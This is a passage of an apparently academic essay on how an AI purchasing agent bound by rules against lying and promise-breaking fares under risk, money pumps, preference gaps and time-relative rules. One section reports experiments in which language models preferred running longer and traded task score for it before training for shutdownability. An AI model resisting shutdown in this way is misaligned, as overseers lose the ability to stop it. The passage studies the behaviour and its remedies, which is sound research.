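The verdict on a single statement can also depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians. Both ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each of these possibilities has a probability of 0.2%, so Doris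 ignores both and fires. A buyer could make the same mistake with a forecast that has a 1.2% chance of being false. If the error is equally likely to come from the Ohio plant or the Quebec plant, the buyer could count it as two risks of 0.6% and ignore both.

A buyer that treats a 0.9% risk as zero has no reason to reduce it, even by making a free phone call to check a figure. It will also treat a 0.9% chance of misquoting a price the same as a 0.9% chance of defrauding all its suppliers.

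### Rounding the expected breach

Barrington proposes rounding expected breaches instead of probabilities. The agent works out the expected number of breaches for each option, giving more weight to serious ones, and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number. It chooses the option with the lowest rounded figure and settles ties by ordinary value. Ordinary value also counts breaches as bad, so small differences in risk still matter a little.

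Suppose the buyer rounds to the nearest 0.1, so that anything below 0.05 becomes zero, and uses the own-lies formula to break ties. The table compares this buyer's decisions with those of the other three. In each case, the alternative is to say nothing and save nothing.

| Offer | Finite weight of 50 | Lexical priority | 1% threshold | Rounding to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% risk of one breach, saves $300 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
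| 2% risk of one breach, saves $5,000 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Claim sent to 100 suppliers, 0.9% chance it is false, saves $60,000 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| One certain breach, saves $60,000 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The rounding buyer does what most people would want in all four cases. It turns down the $300 because a 0.9% risk counts as a $450 loss in the tie-break. It turns down the mass mailing because 100 possible breaches at 0.9% each make 0.9 expected breaches, which is far too many to round away. It also handles the Ohio and Quebec plants, because it adds the risks before rounding, and 0.6% and 0.6% make 1.2% however one divides them. When every option is bad, it treats a 60% risk and a 60.1% risk as equal and chooses between them on money, whereas the lexical buyer would pay anything to avoid the extra 0.1%.

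Rounding creates cliffs. The buyer would give up $1 million to reduce a risk from 5.1% to 4.9%, but then only $100 to reduce it to 4.7%. Barrington welcomes the cliff, because an absolute rule must have some point beyond which no amount of value justifies more risk. The rounding buyer violates Independence. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an agent that violates Continuity or Independence can still make decisions, but its decisions may change in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

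### Ronnie's revolver

Barrington shows this with the case of Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver at Amber. One in 100 of its chambers is loaded. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Suppose he could prevent 1,000 deaths by pulling the trigger.

| | Loaded chamber in place (1%) | Empty chamber in place (99%) | Expected killings by Ronnie | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
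| Pull | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber gets a fright | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Don't pull | 1,000 people die | Nothing happens | 0 | 10 |

If Ronnie rounds to the nearest 0.1, the 0.01 expected killings become zero. Duty then favors neither act, and pulling avoids about ten expected deaths, so he should pull. Yet if he knew whether the chamber in place was loaded or empty, he should not pull in either case.

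This combination violates Independence. Ronnie prefers the 1,000 deaths to killing Amber himself. By Independence, he should also prefer a 1% chance of the deaths to a 1% chance of killing Amber, if nothing happens otherwise. He would rather nothing happened than that Amber got a fright, so replacing the 99% chance of nothing with a 99% chance of a fright should make the killing gamble even worse. By Transitivity, he should therefore prefer not pulling. An unrounded lexical ranking gives the same answer directly, because pulling means 0.01 expected killings rather than none. Under that ranking, Ronnie never pulls, whatever he knows about the chamber.

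Barrington sees merit in both views. It looks absurd that Ronnie should pull when he knows that God, if asked, would tell him not to, wherever the bullet was. But the prohibition applies only when the risk of killing is high, and the reason to pull applies only when lives are at stake. While Ronnie is uncertain, the reason to pull applies and the prohibition does not.

Barrington also argues that anyone who allows small risks must accept this result. Suppose the gun will fire chamber 1, and the 1,000 deaths depend instead on whether the bullet is in chamber 67. Pulling the trigger then carries a 1% risk of killing Amber and prevents a 1% risk of the deaths, which seems a fair trade. The probabilities are the same when the deaths depend on chamber 1, so it is hard to see why the trade would be unfair in that case.

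### Paying not to know

Barrington claims that breaking Independence in this way does not harm an absolutist by its own standards. Ronnie lost two cents by paying to set a machine to fire the gun and then paying again to cancel, but only because he did not look ahead.

With foresight, he can predict that he will cancel no matter what he learns about the chamber, so he never makes the first payment. But he would still like the gun to fire if he could avoid learning about the chamber first, and an exploiter can charge him for that.

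Gustafsson's pump for Independence does so. Suppose the machine is set to fire but will check the chamber first. If the chamber is loaded, it will ask Ronnie whether he wants to cancel. If the chamber is empty, it will fire without asking. Before the check, an exploiter offers to disable the question for a cent. Ronnie foresees that if the machine asked him, he would cancel, because firing would then be a certain killing, and that 1,000 people would die as a result of his cancelling. With the question disabled, the risk of killing is only 1%, which he rounds to zero, so he pays. The gun now fires whether or not the chamber is loaded. It would have done the same for free if he had turned down the exploiter and then declined to cancel, so he is a cent poorer in either case.

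Being resolute would not help an absolutist. To save the fee, Ronnie would have to plan not to cancel and then stick to the plan while knowing that it would kill Amber, which his duty forbids.

A defender might say that Ronnie got something for the fee, because Ronnie took a small risk instead of killing someone knowingly. Barrington's model does not draw this distinction. It measures a breach by its outcome, so Amber's death counts the same whether Ronnie caused it knowingly or by taking a risk. A designer could add the distinction, but the rule would then reward ignorance.

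A purchasing agent that rounds small expected breaches to zero can end up paying to avoid information. Suppose that mentioning a rival quote would save $60,000, the rounding buyer is 97% sure that the quote is still open, and a colleague is about to check. If the buyer mentions the quote before the colleague reports, its 0.03 expected breaches round to zero, and its ordinary score, in thousands of dollars, is 60 − 50 × 0.03 = 58.5. If it hears the report first, it will keep quiet whenever the quote has lapsed, so its score is 0.97 × 60 = 58.2. It would therefore pay up to $300 to stop the colleague from telling it. It could get the same result without paying by hearing the report and mentioning the quote regardless, but it knows it would not do that.

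The finite-weight buyer would not pay to block the report, because it would mention the quote for $60,000 even if the quote had lapsed. The lexical buyer would pay to receive the report. Anyone who wants an honest agent should find the rounding buyer's attitude more worrying than the $300.

Barrington finds another such loophole and admits that it is difficult to justify. An agent that may not do something outright can toss coins and do it only if they all come up heads. The probability of five heads in a row is about 3%, so if the buyer resolved to tell a flat lie only after tossing five heads, the expected number of breaches would be 0.03, which would round to zero. But if the heads came up, lying would be a certain breach, and the buyer would refuse. It would therefore pay for a machine to send the message for it.

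These results count against Barrington's claim that breaking Independence is harmless, but not against the separate argument that training could preserve such a rule by rewarding it. They also give little support to the idea that a coherent agent would turn its rule into a goal about the world. A rounding buyer that wanted to stop paying to stay ignorant could switch to a finite weight or to strict lexical priority. With either change, the rule would still cover only the buyer's own statements, and the buyer would gain no reason to care about the freight agent's statements.

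### The philosophers' dispute over absolute rules

Philosophers have argued about the same four settings as a test of absolute moral rules. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop the skier only by shooting, and you do not know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is always wrong to kill someone who poses a threat by accident, but you may shoot when the chance of an accident is below some threshold. If there are two such skiers, you could be allowed to shoot each of them even though shooting both carries too high a risk of killing at least one who meant no harm.

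Huemer extends the objection to every view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. A rule that forbids any risk of a breach forbids almost everything. Someone who may never break a promise, for instance, can never rule out having made one and forgotten it. If the rule applies only when a breach is certain, it almost never applies. A threshold in between violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If one act is appropriate whether or not you do a second, and the second is appropriate whether or not you do the first, then doing both is appropriate. The principle doesn't cover acts that change each other's effects, such as cutting two wires when cutting either one would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. It does cover two unrelated statements that each carry a 0.9% risk of breaking the rule. A threshold of 1%, for example, would allow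 each statement but forbid making both, because their combined risk is about 1.8%.

An obvious reply is to apply the threshold to the agent's total risk. Barrington suggests something similar for a breach spread over several acts, with finer rounding once the agent has already taken some risk. Huemer thinks the idea fails when there are many acts. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk. Over millions of trials it will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so a limit on total risk would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If each juror has a separate allowance, the proof needed to convict a defendant depends on which trials the jurors have already heard. A buyer with a lifetime allowance of 1% would have a similar problem, because one statement with a 0.9% risk would use up nearly all of it and the buyer would have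 to stay almost silent from then on.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended the threshold against Smith and Jackson in another way. On their view, duties protect individuals, so we should consider the risk to each person and need not add up risks to different people. You may then shoot both skiers, provided the risk of wronging each one is small enough. For the buyer, the limit would apply to each supplier separately. The buyer would be allowed to make one statement to each of a hundred suppliers, because no supplier would face more than a 0.9% chance of hearing something false.

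Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, the soldier must not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because each city has only a 10% chance of being picked. Under the same limit, a buyer could not tell a supplier something that had a 10.1% chance of being false, but could pick one of ten suppliers at random and lie to it. A limit on each supplier's risk is therefore useful only if there is also a limit on the total risk.

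Another defence applies the rule only to what the agent intends. An agent may not know what will happen, but perhaps it knows its own intentions, and then it could refuse any risk of breaking the rule and still be able to act. Huemer's counterexample is a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot says he never intended to harm innocent people, since he did not care whether the people below were innocent and the plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Any sensible rule must still condemn him. An AI buyer could make the same excuse after mentioning a rival quote without checking whether one exists. It could say it never intended to state a falsehood, because a real quote would have served its purpose equally well.

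Other philosophers are more hopeful about strict rules. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach distinguishes several kinds of non-consequentialist theory that the debate had treated as one, and proves both possibility and impossibility results about them.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to multiplying the probability of a breach by its seriousness, which is the first step in using finite weights, thresholds or cut-offs. Tenenbaum thinks a deontologist has no reason to accept this step, though it makes sense for someone who wants to maximize some value. Moral rules apply to intentional acts, and on this view a change in risk changes which act the agent is performing.

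Tenenbaum accepts that probability matters. In one example, you want to drive a truck across farmland where children often play, and you could not see them from the cab. You may not do it, and certainly not in the school holidays, when more children are there. At harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the land, you may be required to drive across if you are carrying food to people in a famine. These judgements show that a higher risk never makes the drive more acceptable, but they don't show that anyone should multiply the risk by a number.

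This suggests that the buyer should pay attention to the kind of statement it makes. If it is only 70% sure that another quote is open, flatly asserting that one is would be a bluff, but it can honestly say "I believe we have another quote, but I haven't confirmed it," which is true whether or not the quote exists. A buyer that can word its statements this way can obey a very strict rule without falling silent. It would probably save less, since an unconfirmed quote puts less pressure on the supplier. The designer would also still have to set a threshold for how sure the buyer must be before it may drop the qualification.

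## Rules that leave some options unranked

The own-lies formula gives every course of events a number, so a buyer that follows it can compare any two options, but a designer may not be able to supply all the numbers. Suppose the manufacturer is about to close a plant, and the buyer has promised the firm that is buying the site to keep the closure secret. A cardboard supplier offers a contract with a discount worth $10,000, plainly assuming that the plant will stay open. If the buyer says nothing, it keeps the contract but misleads the supplier. If it tells the truth, it breaks its promise, loses the contract and has to take one that saves only $2,000.

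Neither course involves a lie. The designer told the buyer to keep its promises and to avoid misleading silences, but did not say which matters more. The buyer therefore has no ranking of the two courses.

### No preference and indifference

If the buyer has no preference between silence and telling the truth, it may be indifferent, meaning it values them exactly equally, or it may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, offering another $1,000 for silence would make it prefer silence, whereas if it has a preferential gap, it could still have no preference.

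In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint but has no preference between either of them and pistachio. A big enough change to one option can create a preference. If the shop put raisins in the mint, Thornley would choose the pistachio. In the same way, the buyer might choose silence if the discount were $1 million.

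No utility function can represent a gap. If having no preference meant having equal utility, pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint, which would make the two kinds equal even though the buyer prefers one of them. The buyer therefore violates Completeness and cannot be an expected utility maximiser. If only expected utility maximisers avoid exploitation, someone should be able to exploit the buyer.

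### Swapping silence for truth and back

The standard pump for Completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, needs three options.

| Option | Buyer's reply to the supplier | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Silence | $10,000 |
| A | Silence | $9,000 |
| B | The truth | $2,000 |

The buyer prefers A+ to A and does not rank B against either. Its reply is due on Friday, and it plans to stay silent and save $10,000 (A+). On Monday a broker offers to change the plan to telling the truth (B), free of charge. The buyer does not prefer A+ to B, so it may accept. On Tuesday the broker offers to restore the original plan for $1,000, which would result in A. The buyer does not prefer B to A, so it may accept. If it accepts both offers, it stays silent on Friday as first planned, but the manufacturer has lost $1,000.

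The buyer could have refused either offer without going against its preferences, so this pump, unlike Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, does not force a loss. A buyer that decided on each offer by tossing a coin would accept both offers a quarter of the time, and would lose $250 on average.

The buyer could protect itself from this broker by refusing every swap it does not strictly prefer, but it could still miss out when the offers come in the other order. Suppose it starts with A and can swap to B, and then from B to A+. If it refuses the first swap, it ends with $9,000 when it could have had $10,000 for the same silence.

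### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley's solution, in *There are no coherence theorems*, is never to choose an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. Once the buyer has turned down silence at $10,000, it will not accept silence at $9,000. It tells the supplier the truth instead, and because it does not rank the truth below silence at $10,000, it has not ended up with something it ranks below what it turned down.

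The policy never makes the buyer act against a strict preference, as long as those preferences are transitive, the buyer knows what offers are coming, and it reasons back from the last one. Suppose the policy rules out A on Tuesday because A is worse than A+, and the buyer prefers A to everything else on offer that day. By Transitivity, everything else is also worse than A+. The buyer would have seen on Monday that every option on Tuesday would be worse than A+, so it would have kept A+.

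Thornley later extended the policy to cover offers that come in the other order. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, an agent rules out any series of trades that ends worse than another available series, then chooses freely among the rest. A buyer that starts with A will then make the first swap if it can see that a later swap leads to A+.

### Petersen's proof

Sami Petersen proved a general result of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent chooses among plans in two steps. At each fork, it first drops every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan exactly as good as one it has dropped. It then drops any surviving plan that was a worse choice than another survivor at an earlier fork. On Tuesday, A and B both survive the first step. But on Monday A was unacceptable, because A+ was available, while B was acceptable. So the buyer drops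 A and tells the truth.

The proof requires that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, and at least one is strictly preferred to the next, the chain never leads back to its starting point. This condition is weaker than Transitivity, and it excludes the cycles that the dean exploited. When the agent knows every offer in advance, it always reaches an end point that was acceptable at the start.

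The result also covers decision trees that include chance events, on two further conditions. The agent's preferences must stay the same throughout, and it must value a plan by averaging over the possible chance outcomes. If the agent chooses the best plan again at each fork, the probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from the last fork can do without this condition on probabilities, but it must use Petersen's second step, because working backwards with only the first step can still lead to a loss.

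### Whether the repair completes the ranking

After turning down silence at $10,000, the buyer will always choose the truth over silence at $9,000, just as if it preferred the truth. Critics conclude that the policy gives the buyer complete preferences, one choice at a time.

Petersen replies that looking at one series of choices hides the difference between a buyer with a complete ranking and a buyer with a gap. Offered A+, A and B, the buyer may pick either A+ or B. A complete ranking allows this only if it ranks A+ and B equally. If the options are instead A+, B and an improved B that saves $3,000, that complete ranking implies that the buyer will always take the improved B, but a buyer with a gap may still take A+. A critic can fit some complete ranking to any single series of choices, but that ranking will give wrong predictions about other choices.

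Petersen also imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

John Wentworth, a researcher who has argued against using unranked options for safety, objects that a designer cares about what an agent does after it picks a plan. If the agent picks a plan at random and then follows it like any other maximiser, the initial randomness may be little comfort. Petersen answers that the agent has no reason to pay to move probability from one acceptable plan to another. That addresses the worry that the buyer will spend money to get its way, but it doesn't help a supplier who wants to know whether the buyer will mislead it.

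Offers that the buyer did not foresee are harder to handle. Its free choices stay free if the offers only rearrange options it already knew about, but if they bring new options, remembering what it turned down can settle some choices that were open before. Petersen proves a limit on this for decision trees without chance. Suppose the options divide into classes, such as silences at different prices and truths at different prices, and the agent can compare options within a class but not between classes. However many offers it meets, it can still choose freely among at least one option from each class. So the buyer may come to reject cheap silences, but it will always be free to choose either the best silence or the best truth.

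### Committing to a complete ranking

Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by closing those gaps. They picture such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a swap. John likes pepperoni pizza best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each can agree to give up that veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, which means they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

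The same deal works for the buyer. Suppose it handles 100 cases like the plant closure. In 40, it starts with silence at $9,000 and can swap to the truth. In the other 60, it starts with the truth and can swap to silence at $10,000. If it refuses every swap that it does not strictly prefer, it stays silent 40 times and tells the truth 60 times. Suppose it instead commits in advance to accept all 40 swaps to the truth and each of the 60 swaps to silence with probability two-thirds. On average, it still stays silent 40 times and tells the truth 60 times, but each silence saves $10,000 instead of $9,000, so the manufacturer gains $40,000.

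Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps in an agent's preferences are unstable, and that an agent that avoids such losses will end up maximising utility. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and point out several weaknesses in it. The argument has the committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, and the contract may need to change as they learn more.

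Thornley replies that the veto causes the loss, and that a buyer with foresight does not need a veto. In the 100 cases, a buyer that knew the odds could compare whole plans. Accepting the swaps keeps the number of truths the same and makes the silences more valuable, so the buyer would choose that plan under Petersen's rule too. It could do so without ranking truth above silence at $9,000 in any other setting. A shortsighted buyer would miss the gain without noticing, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

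Wentworth answers that a buyer who looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. Thornley responds by treating uncertain offers as gambles. If the buyer has a 50% chance of being offered A+ for B, the buyer can compare A with the gamble that B now represents. Petersen's result for decision trees with chance events covers such cases.

The argument is stronger when something other than the buyer does the planning. A designer or a training process could respond to a shortsighted buyer's losses by giving it a complete ranking. Thornley points out that even a complete ranking helps only if some pumps are more likely than others. Suppose the buyer is as likely to miss an improved version of silence by choosing silence too soon as it is to miss an improved version of truth by choosing truth too soon. Making it always choose silence, or always choose truth, then leaves its chance of a loss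 at 50%.

Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep a gap in its preferences, even if money pumps give it no reason to fill the gap. If the buyer came to prefer truth to silence, it would make choices that it doesn't currently object to, so its existing preferences give it no reason to prevent the change.

A buyer that took Wentworth and Lorell's advice could complete its ranking without turning its rules into goals about the world. It would have to decide how many of its own misleading silences are as bad as one of its own broken promises. The number of silences and the number of broken promises do not depend on what the freight agent does.

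### Gustafsson's defence of Completeness

Under Thornley's policy, the buyer's choice between the truth and silence at $9,000 depends on whether it could earlier have chosen silence at $10,000. That option is gone by Tuesday, so the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

Gustafsson considers this irrational. Thornley answers that a designer does not need to settle the question, because it matters only whether agents can make a plan and stick to it, and they clearly can. Unlike the resolute buyer with the faulty forecast rule, this buyer uses its plan only to choose between options it does not rank.

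Gustafsson's pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so someone who rejects his case for Completeness can reject those pumps as they stand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses arguments like Thornley's to suggest that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited area, without a utility function that covers everything.

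### Agents trained to have gaps

In later work, Thornley uses preference gaps to address the problem of agents that resist shutdown. The proposal is to train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories in which it runs for the same amount of time. The agent would try to do well however long it ran, but would have no preference about how long that was.

Thornley proves that such an agent, given some further conditions that competent agents should meet, will never give up anything it values to change its chances of running for longer. Suppose the agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping later with 3. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of stopping early with none and a 90% chance of stopping later with 2. Resisting gives more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. But at each length, allowing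 shutdown gives one more paperclip, so the agent allows shutdown.

To train this behaviour, the experimenters put an agent through the same task many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. They cut its reward for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at the current length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the longer length again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses the shorter one. Since the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length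 at random and then collecting as much as it can.

Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, got this to work with simple agents moving around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to more capable agents and to language models, testing them on tasks not used in training. In a typical prompt, a model writing a policy memo could score 7 or 6 if it stopped on time, and 10 or 8 if it asked for more time. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B put an average probability of 99.5% on running longer, and Llama-3.1-8B put 78.9%. After training, these fell to 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

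*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports a test that differed more from the training. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech could accept a lower score at either length in return for a better chance of running longer, which would raise its expected score from 6 to 6.5. An agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never make this kind of trade. Training cut the average probability of making it from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

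*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to how long the model runs. A model that stops early with a 7-point memo gets full marks, even if it could have produced a 10-point memo by running longer. A model that chose between the two at random would average 8.5 points. The researchers chose this measure because a model that always chose the 10-point memo would have a preference about how long it ran.

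The experiments show that training can produce preference gaps in small models without making them careless. They are weaker evidence that an agent can keep those gaps while trading in the world, because Thornley expects these agents to have complete preferences once deployed. Every realistic action leaves some chance of each length, and the agent ranks gambles that share the same possible lengths.

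None of these experiments trained agents to lack preferences between kinds of act. Thornley suggests in a footnote that the idea could apply wherever a designer wants an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. This would be a poor way to write a rule against lying, because such a rule has to make the agent prefer honesty. Suppose the buyer had preferences only between courses of events in which it told the same number of lies. In the packaging deal, it would have no preference between signing honestly at $100,000 and lying to get $92,000, so it would choose at random. It would also spend nothing on checking a fact it was unsure of.

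A gap fits the plant closure better, since the designer has no view about whether staying silent or telling the truth is worse. But it leaves the buyer free to toss a coin to decide whether to mislead the supplier or break the promise. If the designer would rather have the buyer ask someone, the buyer must rank asking above both.

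## Deciding whose lies count, and when

The own-lies formula subtracts 50 for each of the buyer's lies, whenever it tells them. Suppose a faulty software update, due on Thursday, will make the buyer tell two lies that it would not otherwise tell. The buyer can get the update delayed only by lying to a technician today. A designer might have meant either of two things by "my lies":

All-times formula: U = m − 50 × (lies I ever tell)

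Lies-now formula: U = m − 50 × (lies I tell now)

No money is at stake. Lying to the technician scores −50 on both formulas. Honesty scores −100 on the all-times formula, so the buyer lies. It scores 0 on the lies-now formula, so the buyer tells the truth and then tells the two lies on Thursday.

Both formulas are agent-relative. The lies-now formula is also time-relative, because "now" refers to different moments at different times. On Monday the buyer aims not to lie on Monday, and on Tuesday it aims not to lie on Tuesday. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, calls such rules "moment-relative". A designer who requires the buyer to keep its rule today, even if this leads it to break the rule later, has chosen a moment-relative rule.

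Conflicts like the one over the update are rarer than they may seem, because they arise only when the buyer expects to tell lies that it now ranks as not worth telling. A buyer that keeps following the all-times formula will lie on Thursday only if the lie saves more than $50,000. It already ranks such a lie as worth telling, so it has no reason to prevent it. Portmore makes a related point about people. Suppose that if you spared one person today, you would wrong two others tomorrow, even though you could spare all three. Your best course is still to spare all three, which starts with sparing the one today.

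### Paying to arrange a lie and paying to cancel it

A lies-now buyer can be exploited by a money pump. Suppose a lie told on Tuesday would save $40,000. On Monday the lie is still in the future, so the buyer counts only the saving. On Tuesday the buyer also counts the lie, as a $50,000 loss, and will not want to tell it because the net result is a loss of $10,000.

On Monday a broker offers to commit the buyer to the lie for a fee of 5 (in thousands of dollars). The buyer expects to gain 40 − 5 = 35, so the buyer pays. On Tuesday the broker offers to cancel the commitment for another 5. Going through with the lie would now score 40 − 5 − 50 = −15, and cancelling would score −5 − 5 = −10, so the buyer cancels.

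| Course | Money | Lies on Tuesday | Monday's score | Tuesday's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit, then lie | 35 | 1 | 35 | −15 |
| Commit, then cancel | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The buyer has told no lie, but the manufacturer has lost $10,000. Doing nothing would have been better by both Monday's score and Tuesday's. The loss occurs because the buyer ranks its options differently on the two days, even though its preferences on each day satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory. An all-times buyer would have turned the broker away on Monday, because it would score committing to the lie at −15 on that day too.

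This broker cannot exploit a lies-now buyer that looks ahead. On Monday, the buyer predicts that it would cancel on Tuesday and that committing would leave it with −10, so it refuses.

A cleverer broker can still exploit the buyer. Suppose a colleague has already committed the buyer to Tuesday's lie, and the buyer will be able to cancel on Tuesday for free. On Monday the broker offers to make the commitment irrevocable for 5. The buyer foresees that it would otherwise cancel and save nothing, so it pays, expecting 35. On Tuesday it has to tell the lie. If it had refused the broker and not cancelled, it would have told the same lie and kept the 5, scoring 40 instead of 35 by Monday's formula and −10 instead of −15 by Tuesday's. Ronnie lost money similarly when he paid to stop a machine from asking him whether to cancel its shot.

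On Hedden's view, neither decision has to be irrational, because Monday's buyer and Tuesday's buyer want different things, like the young Russian nobleman and his older self. But the manufacturer should worry more about the lie than about the $5,000. The buyer would have refused to tell that lie if the question had first come up on Tuesday, so anyone who wants a lie from a lies-now buyer can get one by arranging it a day early.

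### Counting the arrangement as a breach

The designer can close this gap by counting it as a breach when the buyer arranges a future lie, on the day it does so. If arranging a lie carries the same penalty as lying, 50, then the broker's first offer scores 40 − 5 − 50 = −15 on Monday and the buyer refuses. It also refuses to make the colleague's commitment irrevocable, then cancels for free on Tuesday and ends with 0. A penalty of 20 would be too small, because the first offer would score 15 and a buyer without foresight would accept it.

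Arranging is harder to define. If it means doing anything that the buyer knows will lead to a lie, then telling the technician the truth counts as arranging two lies on Thursday, and the buyer again does better by lying today. If it means only making an explicit commitment to lie, the buyer can get around the rule. On Monday it could agree to pay a $60,000 penalty unless it confirms the false bid on Tuesday. On Tuesday, lying would then score −10 and refusing would score −60, so the buyer would lie.

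A reasonable middle course is to count as a breach anything the buyer does in order to bring about its own later lie. Agreeing to the penalty would then count, but telling the technician the truth would not.

Another weakness Hammerton points out is that time-relative rules give an agent no reason to take easy precautions. Suppose the buyer could block the faulty update by paying $10 for a software patch. A lies-now buyer would keep the $10, because it would not tell the lies until Thursday. Under a similar rule about promises, it could promise the same delivery slot to three suppliers, because it would not break any of the promises until later.

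To fix this, Hammerton adds a second rule, to commit as few breaches as possible over time, and gives the rule about the present lexical priority over it. The buyer would then refuse to lie to the technician but would buy the patch. If the second rule also has priority over money, the buyer refuses to arrange Tuesday's lie as well, because neither option involves a lie on Monday and the choice therefore depends on the second rule.

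But two rules ranked in this way can still lead to a loss. Suppose a fault will make the buyer tell two lies on Wednesday unless it tells one on Tuesday. On Monday it prefers one lie to two, so it pays the broker $5,000 to commit it to lying on Tuesday. On Tuesday it prefers not to lie now, so it pays another $5,000 to cancel the commitment. It then tells both lies on Wednesday, and the manufacturer has lost $10,000. So the buyer still needs the rule against arranging lies, which would have made it refuse the deal on Monday.

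### When the buyer cannot keep every promise

An agent can nearly always avoid lying by saying nothing, but it can easily make promises that conflict. Hammerton uses promises to show that a constraint that sounds like one rule may be any of four different rules.

Sylvia has promised to meet a friend at two o'clock, and is about to take the last taxi. Two strangers need it to keep similar promises of their own. Most people think that Sylvia should take the taxi and keep her promise, although two other promises will then be broken. Each of these rules gives that answer:

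- Never: do not break promises.
- Never if able: do not break promises when you are able to keep them.
- Fewest ever: break as few of your own promises as possible over time.
- Fewest now: at each moment, break as few of your own promises as possible at that moment.

The rules give different answers when Sylvia made all the promises. Hammerton's cases also apply to the buyer, which might have made promises to three suppliers and be unable to keep them all.

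| Buyer's choice | Never | Never if able | Fewest ever | Fewest now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break one promise today, or break two today | Both are wrong | No verdict | Break one | Break one |
| Break one today, or break two next week | Both are wrong | No verdict | Break one today | Break two next week |

The entries for "never if able" assume that an agent is able to keep its promises only if it can keep all of them together.

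Hammerton thinks the table shows a dilemma for deontologists. "Fewest ever" and "fewest now" require an agent to minimize some quantity, which Hammerton considers a form of consequentialism. The other two rules provide no guidance where most people think the answer is obvious. They don't even forbid the buyer from breaking all three promises.

A designer can ignore the first problem, because it does not matter whether anyone calls the buyer a consequentialist. The second is serious, because the buyer has to act, and if its rule doesn't cover the case, it will act on its other preferences. It might then break whichever promises it would lose the most by keeping.

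Some deontologists think it disrespectful to decide by counting people. They would toss a coin to choose which promises to keep, or hold a lottery that gives more weight to the larger group. If the buyer has to break either one promise or two, a fair coin makes it break 1.5 on average. A lottery that gives the single supplier a one-in-three chance of having its promise kept makes the buyer break about 1.33. Hammerton objects that deciding by chance in this way conflicts with common sense. The suppliers do not know beforehand which group they will be in, so they would presumably prefer the buyer to break only one promise.

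"Fewest ever" has another advantage when applied to promises. As Hammerton observes, someone who has to break a promise has usually gone wrong already, by making conflicting promises or putting off the work. "Fewest ever" rules out that earlier mistake, so a buyer that follows it will check its delivery calendar before promising anything.

### Breaking a rule to prevent one's own later breaches

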